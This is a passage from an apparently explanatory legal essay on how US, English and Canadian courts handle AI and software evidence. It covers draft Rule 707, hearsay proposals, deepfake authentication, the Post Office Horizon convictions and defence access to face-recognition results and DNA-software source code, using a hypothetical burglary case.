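The main test of reliability comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families claimed that a morning sickness drug the mothers had taken had caused their children's birth defects. The lower courts rejected the families' experts because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. This requirement, the *Frye* test, came from a 1923 case about an early lie detector. The US Supreme Court held that Rule 702 had replaced *Frye* in federal courts, and that judges must assess for themselves whether a method is reliable.

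The Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use, and whether specialists accept it. None of these is decisive. Some states still use *Frye*, including Washington, where a judge rejected Joshua Puloka's enhanced video.

Rule 702 now requires the side that calls an expert to show that the testimony probably meets four conditions. It must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), the federal committee's chair, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the rule was amended in 2023 because many courts had been treating these conditions as questions of how much weight to give the testimony, which they left to the jury.

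The last condition is often the hardest for software to meet. For example, good test results on mixtures of two people's DNA would not show that the laboratory's method worked on the DNA from the crowbar, which came from at least three people.

Judges have not always applied the test strictly. In 2009 a National Academy of Sciences report on forensic science found that trial judges rarely excluded or restricted experts called by prosecutors. A new rule for AI that borrows Rule 702's conditions would depend on judges enforcing them more strictly.

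### The officer who pressed the button

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so a prosecutor may be able to avoid it by not calling one. Suppose the detective testifies that she uploaded a still from the pharmacy video and the face-recognition program put Dolan at the top of its list. She cannot explain how the program compares faces or how often it picks the wrong person. Furman describes such a witness as someone who merely "pressed the button".

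Other evidence rules offer only partial protection. The hearsay rule generally stops a witness from repeating what someone said outside court as proof that it was true, but it covers only statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker Google Earth had automatically placed on a map was not hearsay, because no person had made the statement.

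The rules on authenticity are easy to satisfy. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a computer result by describing the process and offering enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it produces accurate results. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify the result in writing instead of testifying. The certificate may prove that the printout came from the program, but the program could still have identified the wrong person. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a proposal by the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried to abolish the first of these rules.

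Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that require specialised knowledge. The detective could reply that she is only reporting what she saw on her screen, not giving an opinion. Dolan's lawyer would then have to rely on Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Many judges would exclude the match, but others might admit it, and appeal courts seldom overturn such decisions.

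### Rule 707, from 2025 to the October meeting

In 2025 the advisory committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The draft covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, but exempted "simple scientific instruments". A machine's output would have to meet Rule 702's four conditions if a person giving the same evidence would have to meet them.

The committee voted eight to one to ask for public comment, according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025) reported that the Justice Department cast the only vote against. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

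The Justice Department thought the proposed rule unnecessary. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* summarises the department's view that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposed rule dealt with speculative future needs. In a 13-page letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* (2026), the department predicted that the rule would "create problems where few problems currently exist".

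Other critics supported the aim but feared that the draft rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage lawyers to offer unreliable evidence. If a rule explains how to get AI output admitted without an expert, more lawyers may try. The Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". Furman reports that the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association also thought the problem was already happening, especially in criminal cases.

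Roth's argument is stronger, because the detective can offer her face match today and the draft would have given the judge more grounds to refuse it. But nobody has counted how often prosecutors offer such evidence without an expert, so we don't know how big the problem is.

Many of the other objections were about wording. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it might cover almost anything a computer prints. Some wanted the rule to set its own standards. One submission in testimony published by U.S. Courts argued that judges should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to fit models and algorithms. But with separate standards, courts could apply one test to a DNA result when an expert testifies and a different test to the same result when no expert does.

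Commenters also disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert. Richard Sullivan, an appeals judge on the committee, had earlier observed that there may be no witness who can explain how a machine learned to do something, though the machine may still be reliable (Law360, *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*).

In May 2026 the committee considered a redraft that addressed several of these points. It applies to "artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for simple instruments. The party offering the evidence would normally have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice, so Dolan's lawyer would learn of the match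 before the detective began to testify.

Under the explanatory note, judges should ask whether the training data represent the population involved in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, and whether independent researchers can get access to it. They should also consider what records the system keeps and whether someone can reproduce the result. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude the evidence. An expert could overcome this by explaining how developers trained the system and presenting good test results. This is a sensible answer to Sullivan, because good test results may be a better reason to trust a program than a full understanding of how it works.

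One of the redraft's two weaknesses is its definition of AI, which covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". DNA software that works without machine learning might fall outside it. Roth had suggested covering "computer-generated conclusions" instead, which would avoid an argument about whether a program counts as AI.

The other is that the expert may never appear before the jury. Once an expert had satisfied the judge before trial, the prosecutor could present the result to the jury without calling one. The note admits that the inability to cross-examine the system is a concern and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that a machine is right. Such a warning may help no more than those required in *Loomis*.

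In May, the committee put off sending the redraft out for comment so it could first consult technical experts at a meeting in Boston on 15 October. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by LCJ, a coalition of corporations and large law firms, describes the meeting's purpose as deciding whether Rule 707 and a separate draft on deepfakes were necessary and, if so, how to write them.

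The October meeting appears to have ended without approval of either draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 has not been formally rejected, but it is still only a proposal, and no federal court has to apply it. The committee had already agreed that the redraft would need another round of public comment before becoming a rule.

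The parent committee, which must approve any draft before publication, next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*. Even if it published a draft in August 2027, the comment period and approval by the judiciary, the Supreme Court and Congress would normally take until December 2029. Similarly, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated in May 2026 that the rule was more than three years away at the earliest.

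### A chatbot names Dolan

Jeffrey Bellin, an evidence scholar at Vanderbilt, has proposed a different solution, which is to expand the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. In his summary, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

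Suppose the detective in Dolan's case gives a chatbot the whole case file and asks who broke into the pharmacy. The chatbot's answer is "Ray Dolan", followed by three paragraphs of reasons. The prosecutor wants the detective to repeat the answer to the jury.

The chatbot's answer is worth almost nothing as evidence. The file already contains the face match, the line-up and the detective's suspicions, which all point to Dolan. The chatbot has no other information about the burglary, so a juror who adds its answer to the rest is counting the same evidence twice.

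Under current law, Dolan's lawyer would object that the answer is misleading and that jurors can draw their own conclusions from the file. Most judges would probably agree and exclude the answer under Rule 403, but they would be using their discretion, and no rule clearly requires them to exclude it. If the answer repeats what the night cleaner told the police, the ordinary hearsay rule also applies to her words.

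Under the redraft of Rule 707, the prosecutor would need an expert or exceptional proof to show that the chatbot reliably identifies burglars from police files. An engineer could explain how a language model chooses words, but that would not show that it chooses the right suspect. A test on 1,000 closed cases would not help much if the model named whomever the police already suspected. The judge should therefore exclude the chatbot's answer.

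The prosecutor's one remaining argument, an awkward one, is that the redraft, read literally, might not cover a chatbot that read the file and said Dolan was guilty. The redraft covers only output that would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness gave it, and a detective who said the same thing would be giving an opinion that jurors do not need, not expert evidence. A judge could avoid this result by comparing the chatbot to a crime analyst, but clearer wording would be safer.

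Bellin's approach avoids this problem. The detective would be repeating an out-of-court statement to prove its truth, so the AI's answer would be hearsay and the judge would exclude it unless an exception applied. None of the usual exceptions fits well. One of the broadest covers statements with strong guarantees of trustworthiness, which an untested guess about who committed a burglary would not have.

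The table compares what each approach would probably admit.

| What the prosecutor offers | Current rules | Redraft of Rule 707 | Bellin's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detective says that a chatbot named Dolan | Probably excluded, but at the judge's discretion | Excluded without proof that the chatbot is reliable | Excluded as hearsay |
| The detective says that the answer led her to check Dolan's phone | Possibly admitted to explain her actions | Same as now, if the jury may not treat the answer as true | Same as now, because it is not offered as true |
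| An officer who only pressed the button reports a face match | May be admitted | Ordinarily excluded without an expert | Excluded unless an exception applies |
| A DNA expert gives an opinion based on well-tested software | Admitted if it meets Rule 702 | Same as now | Probably the same, since experts may rely on some hearsay |

Furman's report gives a reason to doubt the hearsay approach. The usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI system. Bellin could reply that an absent witness can't be cross-examined either, and that the law excludes the witness's statement unless there is some other reason to trust it.

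The hearsay exceptions are a bigger difficulty, because many rest on assumptions about people. Courts admit what someone blurts out after a shock partly because they think the speaker has had no time to invent a lie, a reason that doesn't apply to a program. The exception for routine business records might admit machine output too easily, since a company could run the same unreliable program every day. Judges can refuse records that seem untrustworthy, but they would first have to ask the same questions about testing and error rates as under Rule 707.

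Bellin's proposal works better for the chatbot, while Rule 707 works better for the face match or DNA result, where test results exist and an expert can explain them. Rule-makers could combine the two by treating AI statements as hearsay, with an exception for systems that an expert has shown to be reliable.

### The Post Office and England's presumption

English law has tried putting the burden of proof on each side in turn. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed a computer record in a criminal case only if the party offering it showed that the computer had been working properly. This was not a very demanding check. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted evidence from a store detective, who was not a computer expert, that the tills had been working.

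Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it burdensome and ineffective. From 2000, courts relied on a common-law presumption that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence that it had not. If the defence produced such evidence, the prosecution had to prove that the computer was reliable. This seems unfair to defendants, who would struggle to find evidence of a fault in somebody else's computer.

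Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built for the Post Office, reported shortfalls in branches where no money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, in cases connected with Horizon. Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Her lawyers had hired a computer expert, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could have revealed the system's faults.

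In 2019 a High Court judge found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate the system properly or disclose its problems. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

The presumption contributed to these convictions by allowing prosecutors to rely on Horizon without first proving that it worked. Sub-postmasters needed to prove that it was faulty, but they had no access to the evidence. The Post Office also withheld information, and many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty under pressure.

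In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how criminal courts should treat material generated by software, as distinct from material that a device merely records, such as photographs and text messages. The consultation did not itself change the law. A replacement for the current law that required only a signed statement for each computer would repeat the weakness of section 69. Paul Marshall and other lawyers and computer scientists have proposed that the party relying on a system should first disclose its known faults and error logs. This disclosure would have exposed many of Horizon's problems.

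The presumption is even less useful for AI, because a system can work as designed and still be wrong. A language model can invent a case without malfunctioning, and a working face-recognition program can return an innocent man because the burglar is not in its database. Even if the prosecution could presume that Dolan's match came from a properly working computer, it would still have to show how often such matches are right.

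English law also has a provision close to Bellin's idea. Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 applies when a machine's statement depends on information supplied by a person. The prosecution must prove that the information was accurate before using the statement as evidence of a fact. If Dolan's detective were English, she would have to prove the accuracy of whatever she typed into the chatbot. This would stop her from using a false rumour as input, but it would not show that the chatbot drew the right conclusion from true facts.

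### Canada, Maryland and Louisiana

Canadian courts also use a presumption, but generally require some evidence first. Under the Canada Evidence Act, a party can establish an electronic record's integrity with evidence that the computer was working properly. The party doesn't need to show this if the record was stored by the opposing party, or by an outsider in the ordinary course of business. For expert evidence, Canadian judges apply their own test of relevance, necessity and reliability, and look more closely at new scientific methods.

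In October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council published new guidance for federally appointed judges, which Mach (2026) describes in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* as an updated document on AI tools and deepfakes. The guidance is not binding and creates no new law, according to Lee (2026) in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. Judges are to use existing principles, such as reliability, chain of custody and cross-examination. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that Ontario is preparing formal rules on such evidence, but only for civil cases.

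Some American states have acted without waiting for a federal rule. Since October 2024, Maryland has restricted the use of face matches as evidence in criminal cases. Prosecutors may use them only to establish probable cause for a warrant or at a preliminary hearing, and only with additional, independently obtained evidence. If Dolan lived in Maryland, the jury would not hear the match as proof of identity, and his lawyer could argue that a line-up built around the match was not independent evidence.

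This kind of rule is easier to apply than Rule 707 because a judge does not need to understand the software. But it is harder to adapt if the software improves, and a legislature would need to write another rule for each new tool.

Since August 2025, Louisiana's rules for civil cases have instead required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before offering it. A lawyer who offers false or artificially manipulated evidence without disclosing it can be punished if they knew, or should have known, about the problem. These rules address faked evidence but do not test whether a genuine face match is accurate.

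### Recordings that may be fake

A deepfake is a fabricated image, video or audio recording, usually made with AI, that looks or sounds real. With a suspected deepfake, the question is whether the events in the recording happened. This differs from the question about Dolan's face match, where everyone accepts that the program produced the match and the only doubt is whether it is right.

Suppose a neighbour gives the police a doorbell video in which Dolan carries a crowbar past her house at 2:30 on the morning of the burglary. Under Rule 901, she can normally authenticate it by saying that it came from her camera. The judge asks only whether a reasonable juror could believe her, and the jury decides whether to believe her.

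The advisory committee's draft Rule 901(c) would add two steps. Dolan would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated the video with generative AI. If he did, the prosecutor would have to persuade the judge that the video was more likely than not genuine. The neighbour's word would usually no longer be enough, because a good fake could have fooled her too. Dolan would also have to give notice before trial, unless the judge excused him.

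Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, has suggested eight kinds of evidence that could support a challenge. They include missing data about when and how a file was created, gaps in the record of who has held it, and other evidence that contradicts it. The technology commentator Markus Brinsa notes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) that at most two of the eight involve anything a person can see or hear in the recording. Dolan's lawyer may therefore need the original file and its history, which somebody else controls.

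It is less clear whether Dolan's own sworn denial would be enough. It might be under the draft's wording, because a reasonable juror can sometimes believe a single witness. But the first step would achieve little if every defendant could trigger an inquiry just by denying that a recording was real. The committee should settle this before it adopts the draft, because an innocent person may have no other evidence that a video is fake.

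So far, few judges have had to deal with alleged deepfakes. In early 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed all federal trial judges. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reports that only 15 of the 931 who replied (under 2 per cent) had seen anyone challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake. Most of the 15 had seen it only once.

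The survey counted challenges, though, and a successful fake may never be challenged. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant supplied fabricated recordings that led to an indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the charges and gave no public explanation at the time. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, but the case shows that a fake can lead to charges before any judge examines it.

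Technical detection may not solve the problem. At the October meeting, Shira Anderson of OpenAI told the committee that she did not expect there to be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Watermarks can help, but each company uses its own system, and none is completely reliable. The committee has nevertheless decided to keep its draft in reserve until judges need it. Having the text ready makes sense because federal rules change slowly, but the committee may wait for visible cases while the best fakes go unnoticed.

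As fakes become more common, guilty people also find it easier to dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Lawyers call this the liar's dividend. In *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case described by Lee, the defence suggested that police body-camera footage had been manipulated. The court accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected the claim because nothing supported it. Under the Canadian guidance, judges should neither accept such a claim merely because the technology exists nor reject it without considering it.

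American judges already have some ways to control these arguments. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. Under the same reasoning, Dolan's lawyer could not show jurors a deepfake of a celebrity to make them distrust the neighbour's video. She could still tell them about a missing original file or a timestamp that does not match, even if the judge had found that the video was probably genuine.

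## How the defence can examine and challenge a system

If the judge lets the jury hear the DNA result from the crowbar, Ray Dolan's lawyer can cross-examine the laboratory's analyst, but many of the lawyer's best questions are about the program. LCJ, the coalition of corporations and law firms, sent the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules a list of questions that lawyers ask human experts, such as why they preferred one conclusion to another and whether they have a financial interest. It pointed out that nobody can ask a machine any of them. A chatbot would reply, but its reply would be newly generated text that might have little to do with how it reached its first answer.

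### The right to confront witnesses

The Sixth Amendment gives a defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him. Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors can use an absent witness's "testimonial" statements only if the witness is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them. Roughly, a statement is testimonial if someone made it mainly for use in a prosecution. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the US Supreme Court applied this rule to forensic reports, so a prosecutor can't simply submit a certificate in place of the analyst's testimony.

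Many courts do not apply the rule to what a machine prints. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a laboratory director testified that machines had found alcohol and the drug PCP in a driver's blood. The technicians who ran the machines did not testify. A federal appeals court held that the readings were not the technicians' statements and that a machine is not a witness. It added that the technicians knew what was in the blood only from the printout, so they could not have confirmed or denied it independently.

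This reasoning works well for a simple measurement but is weaker for DNA software, whose developers had to make many choices, such as how to treat missing and false peaks. In 2019 a New York appeals court treated a report from the DNA program TrueAllele as testimonial, but regarded the program's creator, Mark Perlin, as the person who had made the statement. Perlin had testified, so the court found no violation of the defendant's right to confront witnesses.

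In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), an analyst named Rast had tested suspected drugs but did not testify. Her replacement, Longoni, told the jury what her records showed and then gave his "independent opinion" of what each item was. Courts had disagreed about whether prosecutors could do this, according to the UNC School of Government's *U.S. Supreme Court Curtails Substitute Analyst Testimony* (2024). The Court held that when an absent analyst's statements support the expert's opinion only if they are true, the jury is hearing them as evidence of their truth. It did not decide whether Rast's records were testimonial.

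Suppose the analyst who ran the software in Dolan's case has left the laboratory. Her notes record that the swab came from the crowbar and that she set the program to assume three contributors. If a colleague repeats those statements to support the likelihood ratio, Dolan can probably insist on questioning the analyst, provided she wrote the notes mainly for the prosecution. The laboratory could avoid much of this problem by having the colleague redo the analysis.

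*Smith* does not help Dolan challenge the program's own calculation. It also does not help with the face match if the prosecutor never mentions it at trial, because the right to confrontation covers only evidence that the jury hears.

### Roth's substitutes for cross-examination

Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor, took a broader view in "Machine Testimony", a 2017 article in the Yale Law Journal. The law distrusts second-hand human statements because the speaker may have lied, misremembered, misjudged or been unclear. Roth argued that machine output carries similar dangers. A designer may build a program to give false results, a programmer may make a mistake or a bad assumption, an operator may enter the wrong data, and jurors may misread an unclear result. She concluded that some machines can count as "witnesses" under the Sixth Amendment. She argued that since nobody can cross-examine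 a machine, the defendant should have a right to impeach it by showing the jury good reasons to doubt it.

Most of the methods she proposes apply before the trial. They include standards for designing and operating the machine, access to the machine so that the defence can try its own inputs, and disclosure of the machine's earlier results on the same subject. At trial, a programmer might testify, or the law might require other evidence to support the machine's result.

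In her 2026 testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Roth emphasised research licences, which let outsiders run a program without seeing its code. Some developers sell them only to police laboratories or insist on a veto over publication. Roth would let a judge treat such secrecy as a reason to doubt the program's reliability. She also said that warning jurors that computers can be wrong does not replace outside scrutiny.

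Her proposals would usually achieve more than questioning the operator. She cited a 2023 case in which an FBI examiner swore that a person can learn to extract data from a phone in about five minutes and that "The software does all the work." Even a long cross-examination of such an operator might not reveal how often the software makes mistakes.

### Finding out that police used a program

Dolan's lawyer has to know that the detective ran a face search before she can ask for anything else, and no national rule requires police to tell her. Lesley (2026), in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, writes that officers sometimes say only that they identified a suspect through "investigative means". Lesley works for EPIC, a privacy group that wants to ban face recognition. In a 2025 Michigan case, *People v. Clark*, a court rejected a request to find out whether police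 had used the technology, calling it too speculative. But a defendant can offer little more than speculation about a search that police have not disclosed.

Rule 707's notice provision would not solve this problem, because it would apply only to AI evidence that a party offers at trial. *Brady* may not solve it either. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), Florida police did not tell a man accused of selling drugs that a face search had identified him with a one-star confidence rating, or give him the other candidates' photographs. An appeals court rejected his claim because he had not shown a reasonable probability that the photographs would have changed the verdict, which is hard to show without seeing them.

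Dolan's lawyer should look for a gap in the police report between when the detective collected the video and when she first mentioned Dolan's name. The lawyer should then ask in writing whether anyone, including another agency, ran a search.

### The other candidates

Next, she needs the program's inputs, its settings and everything it returned. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) shows how much these can reveal. In November 2019, a man with a handgun robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey. Detectives sent a still from the security video to a state intelligence centre, which found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the raw video to New York City police. A detective there chose his own still, ran another search and named Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees then picked him out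 of separate photo line-ups.

Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024) reports that Arteaga said he had never been to New Jersey. His lawyers asked for thirteen items, including the program's name and version, its error rates, the original and edited images, the full list of candidates, the analyst's notes and qualifications, and the source code. Prosecutors supplied the match report and the first ten candidates for each image, with their scores. Many of the results came in two sets, which suggested that New York police had used more than one database or program.

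The trial judge refused to order the rest. She reasoned that the search had produced only a photograph that looked like the robber, and that the employees' identifications justified the arrest. The appeals court reversed her decision. It pointed out that if the match was wrong, the robber was not in the line-up for the witnesses to choose. The missing items might also weaken confidence in the investigation or point to another suspect. Prosecutors said that Arteaga should subpoena New York police himself, but the court put the burden on the state because the technology was "novel and untested".

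In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court revisited the question in a murder case, *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026). An informant watched a street video recorded near a fatal shooting, recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram username. Police ran the profile photograph through a face-recognition system, which led them to Miles. In one search he ranked eighth out of ten. No witness identified him as the gunman, and no camera recorded the shooting.

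The trial judge had ordered prosecutors to hand over the same thirteen items as in Arteaga's case. The Supreme Court rejected this "mechanical application" and said that what a defendant may see depends on the case. It required prosecutors to identify the tools they had used and explain how they had used them, even though they did not plan to mention the match at trial. This included the software's name and version, information about its error rates, the database, the operator, and the original and edited images. The court thought this would be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. But it reversed the order to produce the source code, because Miles had not yet shown that he needed it. His lawyer had told the justices he did not know how helpful the code would be.

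The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the ruling built on the earlier decision but also narrowed it. The compromise seems sensible for a face search. If Dolan was eighth on one list and first on another, his lawyer can use that without hiring anyone to read code.

She would need similar records for other kinds of AI. For the DNA result, she should ask for every run of the software, since the analyst may have run it assuming three contributors and then four. For a language model, she needs the exact prompt and the model version. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York civil case, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check some financial calculations but could not remember what he had typed. The court tried Copilot itself, could not get repeatable answers and refused to rely on the calculations.

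### Test results and fault records

Dolan's lawyer should also get the program's validation studies (tests on samples with known answers) and check who ran them and on which version. In the New Jersey Appellate Division case *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the prosecution relied on TrueAllele to link Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask that police found after a fatal shooting in Jersey City. Perlin, whose company Cybergenetics sells the program, cited more than thirty validation studies and publications, but did not mention that he and people connected with his company had taken part in the studies. Upturn, a nonprofit that studies technology and justice, told the court that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the prosecution cited.

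Somebody should repeat at least some of the tests after a major change, even though a developer's involvement does not make a study wrong and the new version may be better.

Fault records can be even more useful. A bug report describes an error that someone has noticed, and a change log lists what the developer altered in each version. If the log shows that programmers corrected how the software handles small DNA samples a month after the laboratory analysed the crowbar, Dolan's lawyer can ask the laboratory to run the analysis again. This would cost little because the laboratory already has the data. In the Post Office prosecutions, the defence did not get such records, and people were wrongly convicted.

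### Whether the defence may read the code

A defence expert who reads a program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, may find that the program does not do what its manual or published method describes. New York City's medical examiner developed a DNA program called FST, which analysts used in thousands of prosecutions. According to Upturn, the defence expert Nathaniel Adams read FST's code and found that it contained errors and did not carry out the method described in its validation studies.

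Perlin argued for keeping TrueAllele's code secret because at least ten other groups had developed similar software and a competitor could profit from a leak. He said the defence could already read the published method and test the program online. He also estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read the code, which was about 170,000 lines long. New Jersey's attorney general added that the prosecution had to show that scientists generally accepted the program, not that it was infallible.

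The defence replied that the people who write software make mistakes. Studies of a published method cannot prove that the program follows it correctly. Perlin's estimate of how long the code would take to read is his weakest argument, because a reviewer would concentrate on the parts that affect the result and use software to search the rest.

The two sides also argued about the conditions for an inspection. Cybergenetics first offered to let an expert see the code on its own computer, under video surveillance, with only pen and paper for notes. The expert would have had to hand over the notes and accept an automatic fine of $1 million for any breach. The company later dropped the demand for the notes but kept most of the other conditions. Pickett's lawyers proposed a protective order, in which a judge sets the terms of access and can punish anyone who breaks them. The order would have let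 their expert run the necessary software and copy relevant lines into his report, but would have barred him from working for a competitor or using the material in another case.

The New Jersey Appellate Division ordered disclosure of the code under a protective order. It held that intellectual property law exists to stop competitors from stealing secrets, not to hide relevant information from people on trial. A defendant must still show a "particularized need" for the code. The judge should consider whether an expert supports the request, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and any other relevant factors.

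The court also mentioned coding errors in STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor. STRmix (2021) replied less than two weeks later that some of the information about its software in the briefs was incorrect. New Jersey's experience with the Alcotest breath-testing machine better shows what an inspection may achieve. Outside reviewers found significant errors in its code, and in 2008 the state's Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to keep using the machine's results, with new safeguards.

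Other courts have accepted the secrecy argument. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California trial judge ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code to a man accused of a 1977 murder, and excluded the DNA result when the prosecution did not produce the code. An appeals court overturned both orders because he had not shown that he needed the code to test the program's reliability. Lesley notes that courts in at least five states denied access to information about algorithms on trade-secret grounds between 2013 and 2018. Idaho, by contrast, gives defendants the records behind their pretrial risk scores and bars companies from using trade secrets to block requests for them. A similar law would have helped Eric Loomis challenge COMPAS.

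The New Jersey approach is more convincing when a program's result is important and an expert can say what the review might find. Companies routinely show confidential material to their opponents' experts in civil lawsuits, and a person facing a murder charge has at least as good a reason to see such material.

### When reading the code explains little

A DNA program such as TrueAllele calculates its result from a mathematical model that people wrote down, so a reviewer can compare the code with the model. But a neural network's code may mostly be instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, while its behaviour depends on millions or billions of values, called weights, that it learned from examples. A reviewer could read every line and every weight without discovering why the network gave Dolan's photograph a high score.

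She may learn more from the training examples. The ACLU gave the committee the example of a gunshot detector trained on recordings where sirens are in the background of every gunshot but absent from all the other recordings. The detector may learn to recognise sirens instead of gunshots. Nothing in the code would look wrong, but somebody could expose the problem in minutes by playing the detector a siren without a gunshot.

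An expert could test the face-recognition program in a similar way. She could film 150 volunteers at night with a camera like the one above the pharmacy door, make sure none are in the police database, and search for each one. Every candidate the program returned would then be wrong. If the top candidate in 40 of the 150 searches scored as high as Dolan did, his score would be weak evidence. If none did, it would be much stronger evidence, although the true rate of such false matches could still be as high as about 2 per cent. (When a test finds no errors in *n* independent tries, a common rule puts the upper limit at roughly 3 ÷ *n*.) She should also search with other frames from the four-second video to see whether Dolan stays at the top.

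Testing can miss rare faults. If a coding error affects one DNA mixture in 1,000, a study of 100 random mixtures has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Someone reading the code might spot it. Dolan's lawyer therefore has a good reason to request the DNA software's code, but for the face search she would do better to ask for access to the same version of the program and permission to test it.

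### Who can afford to look

Nearly all of this requires an expert. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that the state must provide a psychiatrist to a poor defendant whose sanity is a serious issue at trial. Many courts have extended this to other experts, but the lawyer usually has to persuade a judge that the defence needs one. The lawyer may also need an expert to get the material. Arteaga had a detailed declaration from a face-recognition specialist and won access to all thirteen items, while Miles had no such declaration and has so far not got the code.

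Dolan's lawyer has about 21 hours for his whole case, and even a well-funded organisation can struggle to get details of a system. In its lawsuit over a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the ACLU questioned five witnesses whom the police had chosen to explain their use of face recognition, and still could not find out which version of the software the police had used.

The ACLU therefore told the committee that whoever offers a machine's result should always have to call an expert. Lawyers cannot question a document, and the documents often come from the company that sells the product. The rule would make the prosecution pay for the first expert, though the defence might still need its own to challenge the testimony. It would also burden a poor defendant who wanted to use machine evidence. Roth thought this objection was limited, because judges can accept familiar sources such as Google Earth without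 an expert.

Nicole Owens, who runs the federal defender's office in Idaho, answered the Justice Department's claim that the problem hardly exists. She said that police officers and case agents increasingly present the results of systems they cannot explain, and that trial judges often rule on this evidence without a written opinion. If so, a search of published cases will miss many of these rulings. Owens wanted the judge to decide first whether there was enough information to assess the system, but she did not ask for source code in every case.

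Public defenders could reduce the cost by sharing experts and test results across a state. Protective orders can hinder this, since even the one that Pickett's lawyers proposed limited the material to his case. Each new defendant may then have to pay someone to find the same error. A judge could instead allow an expert to reuse her findings in other cases while keeping the code secret.

Sometimes the records no longer exist, or nobody can find them. Prosecutors gave Miles four pages of search results, but the state police had no record of a request in his case, and it was unclear where the results had come from. The New Jersey Supreme Court left the trial judge to choose a remedy if prosecutors fail to produce what it ordered. If prosecutors never planned to use a face match, excluding it would weaken their case much less than excluding a line-up built around it, but the New Jersey Appellate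 Division refused to exclude the line-up in Arteaga's case. Dolan's lawyer is therefore more likely to be able to tell jurors what the police cannot produce than to keep out the night cleaner's testimony.

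## Duties to review AI output, and who answers for errors

Several officials have a chance to question the AI outputs in Ray Dolan's file before his lawyer requests any records. An officer signs the police report, a prosecutor approves the charge and a judge reads the risk score. Legislatures and courts are writing rules about what these officials must do before they act on AI output. Almost all of the rules require some human involvement, but some require little more than a signature, while others forbid the official to use the output at all.

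### From a signature to a ban

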